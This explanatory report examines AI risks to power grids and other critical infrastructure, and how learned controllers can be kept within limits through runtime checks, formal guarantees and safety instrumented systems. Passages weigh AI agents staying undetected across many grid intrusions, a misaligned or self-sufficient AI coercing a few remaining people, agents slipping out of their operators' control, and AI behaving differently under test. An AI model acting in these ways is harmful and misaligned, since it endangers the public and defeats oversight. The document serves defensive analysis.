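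Van der Merwe considered two ways to keep so many people without power for a week. An attacker could physically damage critical grid equipment, or set off a cascading blackout and then prevent operators from ending it. He found no single technical step that makes either impossible. The main constraint was coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

That constraint might not last if AI agents could do the work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes a skilled criminal limited mainly by human labour, and argues that agents remove this limit. A criminal who can cheaply attack thousands of companies makes money even if nearly every attempt fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that AI programs could coordinate attacks on many targets at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on AISI's Zero Energy range, the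 computing for 100 intrusions would cost less than $17,000.

However, a failed attempt is a bigger setback in an attack on a grid than in ordinary crime, because a utility that catches an intruder can warn the whole industry, while a company that catches a thief has little effect on the thief's other victims. Suppose an attack needs agents inside 100 sites, and each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, as Claude Mythos Preview's did on AISI's Cooling Tower range. The agents would fail about 230 times before they were inside every site. If each failure had a 1% chance of leading to an industry-wide warning, the chance of at least one warning would be about 90%. If each failure had a 0.1% chance, that figure would fall to about 21%. An agent that is hard to detect would therefore help the attacker more than one that is cheap to run.

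A warning only helps if people act on it. At the large Polish heat plant, security software detected a probable attempt to steal login details months before the December attack. An intruder was still able to get in at the end of the year, although CERT Polska could not confirm it was the same one. If utilities often respond this slowly, the attacker's chances are better than calculated.

Cheap agents would probably remove much of the labour constraint, but not the need for secrecy, good timing and knowledge of each plant's physical process. Agents that got in early would have to stay hidden until the rest were ready. The published tests offer little evidence on whether they could, since AISI's test ranges had no staff looking for intruders and involved one network at a time.

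Governments also risk retaliation. Van der Merwe thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation discourages them outside open conflict. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore models a more restrained attack, in which a hostile group cuts off power to about a million US customers and tries to avoid making retaliation certain. States seem willing to cause outages once they have decided to use force. The US military reportedly turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 during its mission to capture Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*.

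The threat of retaliation can't prevent an accident. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised one such possibility. A state could break into the systems behind another country's food or water supply, lose control of its AI agent there and cause an outage it didn't order. The threat might also deter a misaligned AI system less than it deters a state, because the system would have no country to protect, though it would still need electricity.

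Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it, because AI that let unskilled attackers cause that much damage would probably create worse dangers in other fields. He finds $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and suggests that the ability to carry them out might be a more useful warning sign. At the same cost per person, a $10 billion attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day.

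### Running machines without people

To survive without people, an AI system would need power stations, mines and chip factories to keep working. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss when AI could survive this way. Cotra calls the milestone *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died.

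Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Once a humanoid robot has every necessary human ability, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more affordable ones. He also doubts that such a prototype is close, because today's robots lack the touch and precision of a human hand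 and break down too often.

Cotra thinks poor software limits robots more than poor hardware does. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could make them much more useful. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time by training on very broad data, and she expects robots to learn physical tasks in a similar way. She also thinks very intelligent AI might need few humanoid robots, because it could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this might work eventually, but thinks it could take decades.

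The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. That fits Cotra's view that millions of bodies might be enough, although it is far short of Lee's 100 million. But if each robot lasts only one year, about 5 million will be working then, and if each lasts only a week, fewer than 100,000 will be.

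They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since demand for AI chips exceeds supply. A system that was capable enough could also learn by experiment, doing the job badly at first.

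People would remain necessary for some time even if Cotra is right. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides industrial automation into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones, and raises physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines reproduce within days or weeks. Forethought expects physical work to be slower to automate than office work because the tasks are more varied, the training data is expensive, and factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train.

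Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year at the start of the second stage, while the latest doubling took six years. The estimate is based on US manufacturing, which uses about two dollars of buildings and machines for each dollar of value it adds in a year. At that rate, factories would take two years to produce their own value in new equipment, and Forethought assumes that better management by AI would shorten this. The estimate leaves out limits on raw materials and assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. It can't settle Lee's disagreement with Cotra, because Lee disputes that the robots' bodies would be good enough.

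The first stage matters for control because workers can refuse to cooperate. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current population of AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, she warns, an AI system might need only a small group of coerced people or willing helpers. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far soon, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. For example, a mine in Chile may still need a person on site for 1% of the work.

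Lee and Cotra would both watch the number, quality and cost of humanoid robots over the next few years. If robots improve quickly but few of them are humanoid, Lee will take that as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra also wants someone to track how many people each part of the AI supply chain needs and whether that number falls.

### Whether safety rules slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because safety rules hold it back. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A grid operator has similar reasons to distrust a controller that has been shown to work only in simulation.

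Electricity companies' behaviour mostly supports this argument, since fewer than a quarter of the grid operators in the surveys cited earlier used AI in daily operations. Lee's account of Waymo also supports it, because the company has working driverless cars but still needs years to build more and win regulators' approval. Part of that delay comes from cost and manufacturing, though, so it would shrink if robots became cheap, even under strict safety rules.

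Some evidence also suggests that owners' caution is an unreliable safeguard. In both Google's data centres and California's wildfire systems, owners gave AI authority over equipment once the benefits were clear and they could limit its actions. Competition could lead other owners to do the same with weaker limits.

Slow adoption also does little to stop an intruder, who can use AI to attack a plant whose owner has never installed any. The Polish grid operators sensibly allowed their own network to communicate with a wind farm's controller only through a restricted type of link, and the affected farm followed this rule. But no rule covered the administrative settings of the mobile router that carried the link, and the attackers used that router to reach the heat plant.

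## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

A separate program can check each command from a learned controller before it reaches the equipment, and block or change any command that would break a safe limit. This is called runtime assurance. The checking program is usually much simpler than the controller, so engineers can test it thoroughly even if they can't explain why the controller chose a particular command. A more ambitious approach is to prove before installation that the controller will stay within its limits. Both depend on an accurate model of the equipment and a complete list of the limits.

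To see how the methods differ, suppose a learned controller sets how fast a water tank fills, and the tank overflows at 10 m.

### Bounds on each command

The simplest check compares a command with fixed numbers. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a house in which a fixed rule banned thermostat settings below 17°C, whatever the learned controller requested. A rate limit works similarly, for example by allowing a valve to open by no more than 10% a minute. Google's data centres, described earlier, used two separate sets of constraints.

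Fixed bounds are easy to implement and test, but they limit the command rather than its result. If the tank's inlet can raise the level by 0.5 m a minute, a command to fill at that rate is harmless when the level is 2 m but causes an overflow after four minutes when it is 8 m. A bound strict enough for a nearly full tank would make filling an empty one needlessly slow, so a better check has to take the level into account.

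### A trusted backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs the untrusted controller with a simple backup that engineers already trust. A monitor predicts what each command would do. It passes the command on unchanged if the predicted state is safe, and otherwise sends the backup's command (*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, 2022).

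The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose the monitor checks the tank once a minute, and the inlet keeps filling at full speed for a minute after it is ordered to close. If the level is 9.4 m and the tank fills at 0.5 m a minute, the level will be 9.9 m at the next check, which is still below the limit. But if the backup only then orders the inlet to close, the level will rise another 0.5 m and the tank will overflow.

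*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version that avoids this mistake. Before passing a command, the monitor simulates carrying it out and then switching to the backup. It passes the command only if the system would stay within the limits throughout and reach a state that the backup can keep safe from then on. Filling the tank at full speed adds 0.5 m before the next check and another 0.5 m while the valve closes, so the monitor must switch to the backup whenever the level is above 9 m.

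The backup only has to keep the equipment safe, so it can be inefficient, but choosing it still takes care. A learned controller on the InnoCube satellite turned the spacecraft by commanding three spinning wheels. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) reports that an independent monitor would have stopped all commands, and later cut power to the wheels, if the satellite had broken a limit. This was safe because the satellite could generate enough power even while tumbling. A robot arm holding something heavy, by contrast, might need to keep holding it. The InnoCube monitor never had to intervene in the reported experiments, so they provide more evidence about the learned controller than about the monitor.

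### Shields

A shield removes forbidden actions and lets the controller choose among the rest. Engineers write the shield's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. One rule might be that a pump must never restart within ten minutes of stopping. A fixed bound can't express this rule, because whether "start" is safe depends on when the pump last stopped.

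The software that builds the shield also uses a simplified model of the plant to find situations in which a violation has become unavoidable, and forbids actions that could lead to them. For the tank, this would rule out filling at full speed above 9 m, for the same reason that the Simplex monitor hands over control at that level.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) used shields while controllers were still learning by trial and error. The shielded controllers performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better. The shield did not depend on how the learning algorithm worked, so engineers could in principle replace the controller and keep the shield. The main drawback was that the shield needed an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

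In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by using ranges instead of exact probabilities. Suppose engineers know only that a valve sticks between 1% and 3% of the time. The shield plans for whichever value in that range is most dangerous. The team proved that the shield permits every strategy that is safe under this assumption and blocks all others. Safety is therefore guaranteed as long as the true probability lies within the range. If the ranges are estimated from data, the guarantee holds with a stated level of statistical confidence.

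### Barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the equipment down as it approaches a limit, instead of waiting until the backup has to take over. Engineers define a margin *h*, which is positive inside the limit and zero at it. Each command must then satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin can shrink no faster than α times its current value, so it cannot shrink at all once it reaches zero.

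For the tank, the margin *h* is 10 m minus the level. The margin shrinks as fast as the level rises, so the condition limits the rise to α × *h*. If the level is 8 m and α is 0.1 per minute, the fastest permitted rise is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 m a minute, and a command for 0.5 m a minute is cut to 0.2. At 9.5 m, the limit is 0.05 m a minute.

| Level | Margin *h* | Fastest rise if α = 0.1 | Fastest rise if α = 0.5 |
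|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | 0.5 m a minute | 2.5 m a minute |
| 8 m | 2 m | 0.2 m a minute | 1 m a minute |
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.1 m a minute | 0.5 m a minute |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m a minute | 0.25 m a minute |
| 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the controller always fills as fast as the condition allows, the margin after *t* minutes is its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt). A tank that starts at 8 m with α at 0.1 reaches about 9.26 m after ten minutes and 9.9 m after half an hour, but never 10 m. A larger α interferes less with the controller but gives a slow valve less time to respond. With α at 0.5, the command for 0.5 m a minute passes unchanged until the level reaches 9 m.

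The guarantee assumes that the filter checks continuously. If it checks the tank only every 15 minutes and allows a rise of 0.2 m a minute at 8 m, the level rises 3 m before the next check and the tank overflows. With α at 0.1, checks must be no more than ten minutes apart. The equipment must also be capable of meeting the filter's condition. If rain adds 0.1 m a minute through an open roof and the tank has no drain, no valve command can satisfy the condition at 9.5 m.

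The filter usually replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes this kind of correction for data centres, along with testing controllers on a digital twin before they run the real cooling. But the correction is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a power-grid method in which violations of up to about 1% of the normal voltage remained after the correction. These were tolerable in operation, but the review concludes that such a method can't guarantee safety without a separate fallback.

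*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that barrier functions can make commands switch rapidly back and forth near a limit, and that finding the nearest safe command takes computing time. It favors Simplex for small, time-sensitive devices. A cheap pump controller, for example, might not have the processing power for more than Simplex.

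### A test on a fighter jet

In September 2024, US Air Force test pilots tried to push a modified F-16 past limits enforced by Guardrails, a barrier-function system. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe 14 tests over five flights. They believe this was the first use of the method on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails calculated whether the jet could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking a limit. This matters because a jet that is above its minimum altitude but diving steeply may be unable to recover in time. The system then blended the pilot's command with the command for that turn:

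command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the jet was far from any limit, λ was close to zero and the pilot flew normally. λ rose towards 1 as the jet approached the edge of the region from which the turn would still work.

In one test, guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then descend below the lower one. The pilot kept partial control throughout. The guardrails also kept the jet out of a restricted area when the pilot repeatedly tried to turn into it.

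The acceleration limits held less well. The team put a fixed bound on the command to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. The measured force went past these limits by fractions of a g because the jet's actuators behaved in more complicated ways than the model assumed. The team still counted all 14 tests as successes and says a safety margin on the command or a better model could remove the overshoots. The jet also bobbed up and down slightly when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails sometimes intervened earlier than necessary.

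A pilot who deliberately tries to break a limit is a reasonable substitute for a faulty controller, but these flights did not test a learned controller. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applied a barrier-function filter to learned controllers on a seven-joint robot arm and a 19-joint humanoid. The filter greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it did not measurably worsen normal performance.

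### When the model or the sensors are wrong

Any method that predicts the result of a command can fail if the equipment doesn't behave as the model predicts. *RAYA* (2026) tested this with small drones flying figure-eights in the wind from two fans. In one set of flights, the drone's aerodynamics differed from the model, and in another, the drone had a motor fault that the model left out. A controller with a barrier function completed none of its ten missions. The paper's method, which uses a learned estimate of whether the drone can still recover, completed all ten, although one drone touched the floor on the way. Ten flights are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that a barrier function offers little protection when its model is badly wrong.

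Learning the model from data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter with a learned model on six simulated tasks. The filter worked on tasks such as flying a drone, but never enforced the speed limit on two walking and running robots. The learned model was so inaccurate for those robots that the filter's condition became trivially easy to satisfy. A filter in this state can run without reporting an error yet give no protection. Engineers could have predicted the failure by measuring the model's error first.

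False sensor data can defeat a filter even if its model is perfect. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 1 m too low. When the true level is 9.5 m, the filter caps the rise at 0.15 m a minute instead of 0.05. When the tank is full, the sensor reads 9 m, and the filter still allows the level to rise by 0.1 m a minute. A shield or the monitor in a Simplex system would fail in the same way if it used the same sensor.

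A second sensor of a different type would help, as would comparing the level with the amount of water that has flowed in. The InnoCube team diagnosed problems in flight this way. It compared the commands with the wheels' speeds and the satellite's orientation, which let it distinguish wheels that started late, sometimes by about 20 seconds, from false readings. An intruder who can falsify all the readings consistently could still defeat these comparisons. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models for planning and control, adds that errors in observations can persist when a system uses them to update itself. A week of wrong readings might therefore affect a controller's decisions long after operators replace the sensor.

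### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the limits that engineers give it. The barrier function for the tank prevents an overflow but would not stop the tank from running dry, which could damage a pump downstream. Engineers could add a second barrier for the minimum level. But neither barrier limits how long water stays in the tank, so the controller might keep it nearly full for weeks and the water would go stale.

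Luo and colleagues found that even the known limits are hard to write down. Comfort is a familiar requirement, but it has no standard definition. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* found that some studies measured how far temperatures strayed from a target, while another estimated the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied. A controller could therefore meet one of these definitions but not the other.

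Methods such as STPA, described earlier, help engineers look for missing limits but can't show that the list of limits is complete. Engineers can also restrict the controller to conditions they have already studied, as Google did, which leaves fewer situations where an unknown hazard could appear.

### Safe at each site, dangerous together

Checks on individual machines can miss a fault in the overall plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulation that a monitor on a car's basic driving was not enough when the car received faulty high-level commands. For example, a monitor that prevents collisions will not stop a car from entering the wrong lane if it can do so without hitting anything. The researchers needed a second check that compared each command with the car's mission.

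Thousands of sites create a similar problem. Suppose 10,000 water tanks each have a 100-kilowatt pump, and their controllers all start pumping when electricity becomes cheap at midnight. No tank comes close to overflowing, so every barrier function allows the command. But demand on the grid jumps by 1 gigawatt, two-thirds of the jump in the earlier 30-gigawatt grid example.

Preventing this requires a limit on the total. Suppose the grid can safely absorb a 200-megawatt increase in demand in any one minute. Dividing this equally would give each site 20 kilowatts, which is too little to start a pump that draws either 100 kilowatts or nothing. A coordinator could instead issue permits for up to 2,000 pumps to start each minute. It would need data on which pumps were running and where, because a total that is safe for the whole grid could still overload one line.

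The pumps also need a rule for when they can't reach the coordinator. If they wait, some tanks could run dry. If they start without a permit, a communications failure could cause the surge that the permits were meant to prevent. One compromise is to let a pump start without a permit only when its tank is nearly empty, and to reserve part of the 200 megawatts for such cases.

A random delay would avoid some of this complexity and require no communication. If each pump waits for a random time of up to 30 minutes, about 333 pumps start each minute on average, adding roughly 33 megawatts. But it isn't safe to delay a pump that must stop because its tank is full. If many tanks fill at once, the local limits require the pumps to stop together, even if the sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid. Engineers would have to keep the tanks from filling at the same time, for instance by staggering the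 starts.

Either limit has to run somewhere that the learned controller and its update system can't change. Otherwise, the same fault or intruder could remove it from every site at once. It also has to apply across competing companies, because if five of them each keep to 200 megawatts a minute, their customers could still add a total of 1 gigawatt a minute. Each test described above involved a single machine, so the tests provide no direct evidence that a limit across thousands of sites would work.

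### Proving safety in advance

Runtime checks stop a bad command at the last moment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of AI for critical uses should also provide a mathematical guarantee before they deploy it. They call a system with such a guarantee *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about. For the tank, it would say how the level responds to the valve and to customers' use of water.
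- A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, such as a probability of overflow below one in a million per year.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that people can check. It shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss serious faults. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A future system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut that rate to less than 0.4%.

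A guarantee doesn't require people to understand the AI. Finding a proof may be very difficult, but checking one is much easier, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. Developers could therefore use an untrusted AI to search for proofs, since the checker would reject any that were wrong.

Researchers have already produced guarantees for small learned controllers. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to heat and cool a simulated home with several zones. They then certified one of the networks using a limit on how sharply its output could change when its inputs changed, which let them cover a whole range of temperatures by calculation instead of testing each one. The controller passed with a margin of 2.003°C. This shows that a controller for a narrow task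 can be certified after training, but the guarantee applies to the simulated home and may not hold in a real one, where someone might leave a window open all night.

Proof and runtime checks can also be combined. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car with monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that has to meet a smaller set of essential safety rules.

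### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort described here to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its first director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad". In April 2025, nine research teams were due to work on such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

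The programme has since moved away from physical equipment. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said AI had advanced faster than he expected, so it no longer seemed worth funding a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. It then made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a planned funding call for physical systems, although existing projects can finish.

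By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann had become programme director, and Dalrymple was technical adviser. The programme was due to end in late 2027, and ARIA had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change. The original plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but quick international agreement now seems less likely, so the new plan concentrates on making society more resilient. Software also gives faster results than physical plants, which matters if AI is advancing quickly.

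The change could still help to protect infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was to secure the internet connections of power grids and water systems with a firewall whose software is proven to work correctly. An earlier US military research programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But securing a connection against intruders doesn't stop a learned controller from sending a bad command by mistake.

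Ammann's plan keeps physical control as a later goal. It describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. This is essentially the Simplex architecture with a stronger guarantee. After the change of direction, the programme is less likely to demonstrate this design in a working plant before the end of 2027.

### Can the world model be good enough?

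The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately. A proof about a model guarantees little about a real city if the model leaves out how people, weather and other machines will behave.

Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee accounts for errors in the model, but it is only useful over many steps if the model is very accurate. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is about 90%. If ε is one in 10,000, it is less than 0.01%.

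They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be too. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only enough for one plan to work, while a verifier has to cover every way things could go wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, which may happen because a controller predicts badly. Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

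Machine learning might supply better models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a system learns from experience but that researchers can still analyse formally and whose error they can measure. The proposal is mostly a research agenda. Yu warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also come from its memory, planning or the way it carries out commands.

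It is more practical to begin with narrow plants that engineers already understand. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems in known or controlled environments, and that they routinely write safety specifications when designing controllers. A water tank, for example, is easier to model than a city because its level depends on how much water enters and leaves. Its main limit is also simple enough to state in one sentence.

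Engineers can also require the proof to hold for a range of human behavior, instead of predicting exactly what people will do. For example, a proof that the tank won't overflow even if customers use no water also covers every higher level of use, so engineers don't need to model thousands of households. A controller designed this way is more cautious than it usually needs to be.

But even a narrow plant is connected to the outside world. A proof for one tank would not cover a falsified sensor unless the model included it, and proofs for 10,000 separate tanks would not cover their combined demand on the grid. Engineers would need another model for the grid and another specification for the total demand. Starting with narrow plants makes the first proofs achievable, but those proofs leave out the connections that create most of the risk from wide reach.

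## How can plants and networks survive a controller that fails?

A plant can survive a faulty or hostile controller if the equipment that prevents a disaster operates independently of it. Separate safety equipment can shut the plant down, limits on the controller's connections can confine the damage to a few sites, and trained staff can run the service by hand during repairs. These measures cost money or reduce efficiency, so owners are tempted to cut them back in years when nothing goes wrong.

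### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring a plant to a safe state when the plant crosses a limit. If the ordinary controller lets the pressure in a vessel rise from its usual 10 bar to a limit of 14, the SIS closes the supply valves, whatever the controller commands. Unlike a runtime monitor, which has to check the controller's commands, an SIS reacts only to the state of the plant, so it works the same way whether the controller is faulty, hijacked or misaligned.

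The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61508. It contains two kinds of requirement, as Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, explains: what the safety function must do, and how likely it must be to work. Engineers express the second as a safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the bands for protection that a plant needs only occasionally:

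| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 |

Protection that has to work continuously has a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead. For machinery, Pilz's *IEC 62061* puts SIL 3 at less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years.

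The association, an industry group, works through a typical example. Three sensors measure the pressure, and the system acts if at least two readings are too high. Duplicated electronics then close two valves, either of which can stop the flow. On the first calculation, this arrangement fails about once in every 777 times it is needed.

Most of that risk comes from faults that affect both valves. By the association's formulas, a single valve would fail on about 1 demand in 105, and two valves with independent faults would fail together on about 1 in 8,000. But the association assumes that a tenth of dangerous faults affect both valves, perhaps because the same crew fitted them wrongly, and this raises the chance of both failing to about 1 in 950.

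Allowing for more shared faults in the three sensors raises the system's calculated chance of failing on demand to 1 in 717. The association then drops the assumption that yearly tests find every fault. In its example, the valve test doesn't check for internal leaks, so it finds only 85% of dangerous faults. The rest remain until someone restores the valve to new condition. With similar corrections for the other parts, the system fails on 1 demand in 295. That is still SIL 2, but the system is more than twice as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested.

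A learned controller can also make the plant rely on this protection more often. If the SIS has to act once in ten years and fails 1 time in 295, an accident would occur about once in 2,950 years. If the controller saves energy by running closer to the limit, and the SIS has to act every year, the interval falls to 295 years. If a hostile controller pushed 1,000 such plants past their limits at once, the SIS would fail at about three of them on average.

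The other 997 plants would shut down. Shutting down is acceptable for a refinery, but some services cannot stop without causing harm. A safety system that cuts off a hospital's electricity may cause the injury it was meant to prevent. Even in a refinery, owners have to pay for the extra equipment, regular tests and occasional false alarms that halt production.

### Triton and the meaning of independence

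These calculations cover random hardware faults but not attacks. In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to attack a refinery's Triconex SIS, made by Schneider Electric. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged*, the attack would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the SIS shut the refinery down twice.

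Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* traces the shutdown to a check that compares the program code in redundant processors. The design therefore failed safely, but the refinery was also lucky, because more carefully written malware might have passed the check and left the plant running without protection.

Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that the intruders did not need a flaw in the product. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* describes how the owner had connected the safety system to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice, and had left a physical key on the controller in the position that allows reprogramming. SearchSecurity quoted Schneider's advice never to leave the key in that position except while configuring the controller.

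The same SIS protects more than 15,000 sites, according to Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems*. Dragos thought the malware was probably no immediate threat to the other sites, because the intruders had tailored it closely to its target. The intruders spent almost a year in the refinery's networks before they reached the computer that programs the SIS, according to Google, which later bought the company that investigated. AI agents that could tailor malware faster would weaken Dragos' reassurance.

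The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* and an FBI notice about Triton both recommend that owners audit these keys and let data leave the SIS only through a one-way link. Owners who follow this advice have to send someone to the site for every change to the safety program.

### AI inside the safety function

IEC 61508 discourages engineers from putting a learned system inside the SIS that protects a plant from a learned controller. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), Part 3 of the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above because AI makes it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable.

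A complete ban would give up some protection, because a camera with a learned vision system might notice a person in a robot's path when no simple sensor could. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, sets out how to judge such uses of AI. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by its role, as shown in the table below. The examples in the table are not from the report.

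| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in the safety system | Decides when to close the shut-off valves |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | Diagnoses a worn valve |
| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system | Helps engineers test its software |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Runs the vessel near its limit, so the SIS acts more often |
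| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | Plans deliveries on an isolated computer |

A second scale describes how well engineers can check the technology. They can check Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with extra methods. According to the report, Class III had no known adequate method at the time of publication, so such AI is acceptable only at Level D. Deep neural networks usually belong in Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be Class I. A system that keeps learning in service is also acceptable only at Level D. An owner who wanted such a controller in a refinery would therefore have to show that nothing it learned could affect the SIS.

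*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft, describes three designs for AI in safety work. Two of them, a simple backup and a supervisor that enforces limits, are runtime checks of the kind already described. If neither is possible, engineers can use the third, which combines several AI systems and compares their outputs. This is the weakest option because the systems may share a flaw. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware for each system, but two models would still miss the same hazard if it appeared in neither set of training data.

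### Limits on reach

A safety system protects one plant. To keep a failure from spreading to hundreds, owners have to limit what any one controller can command.

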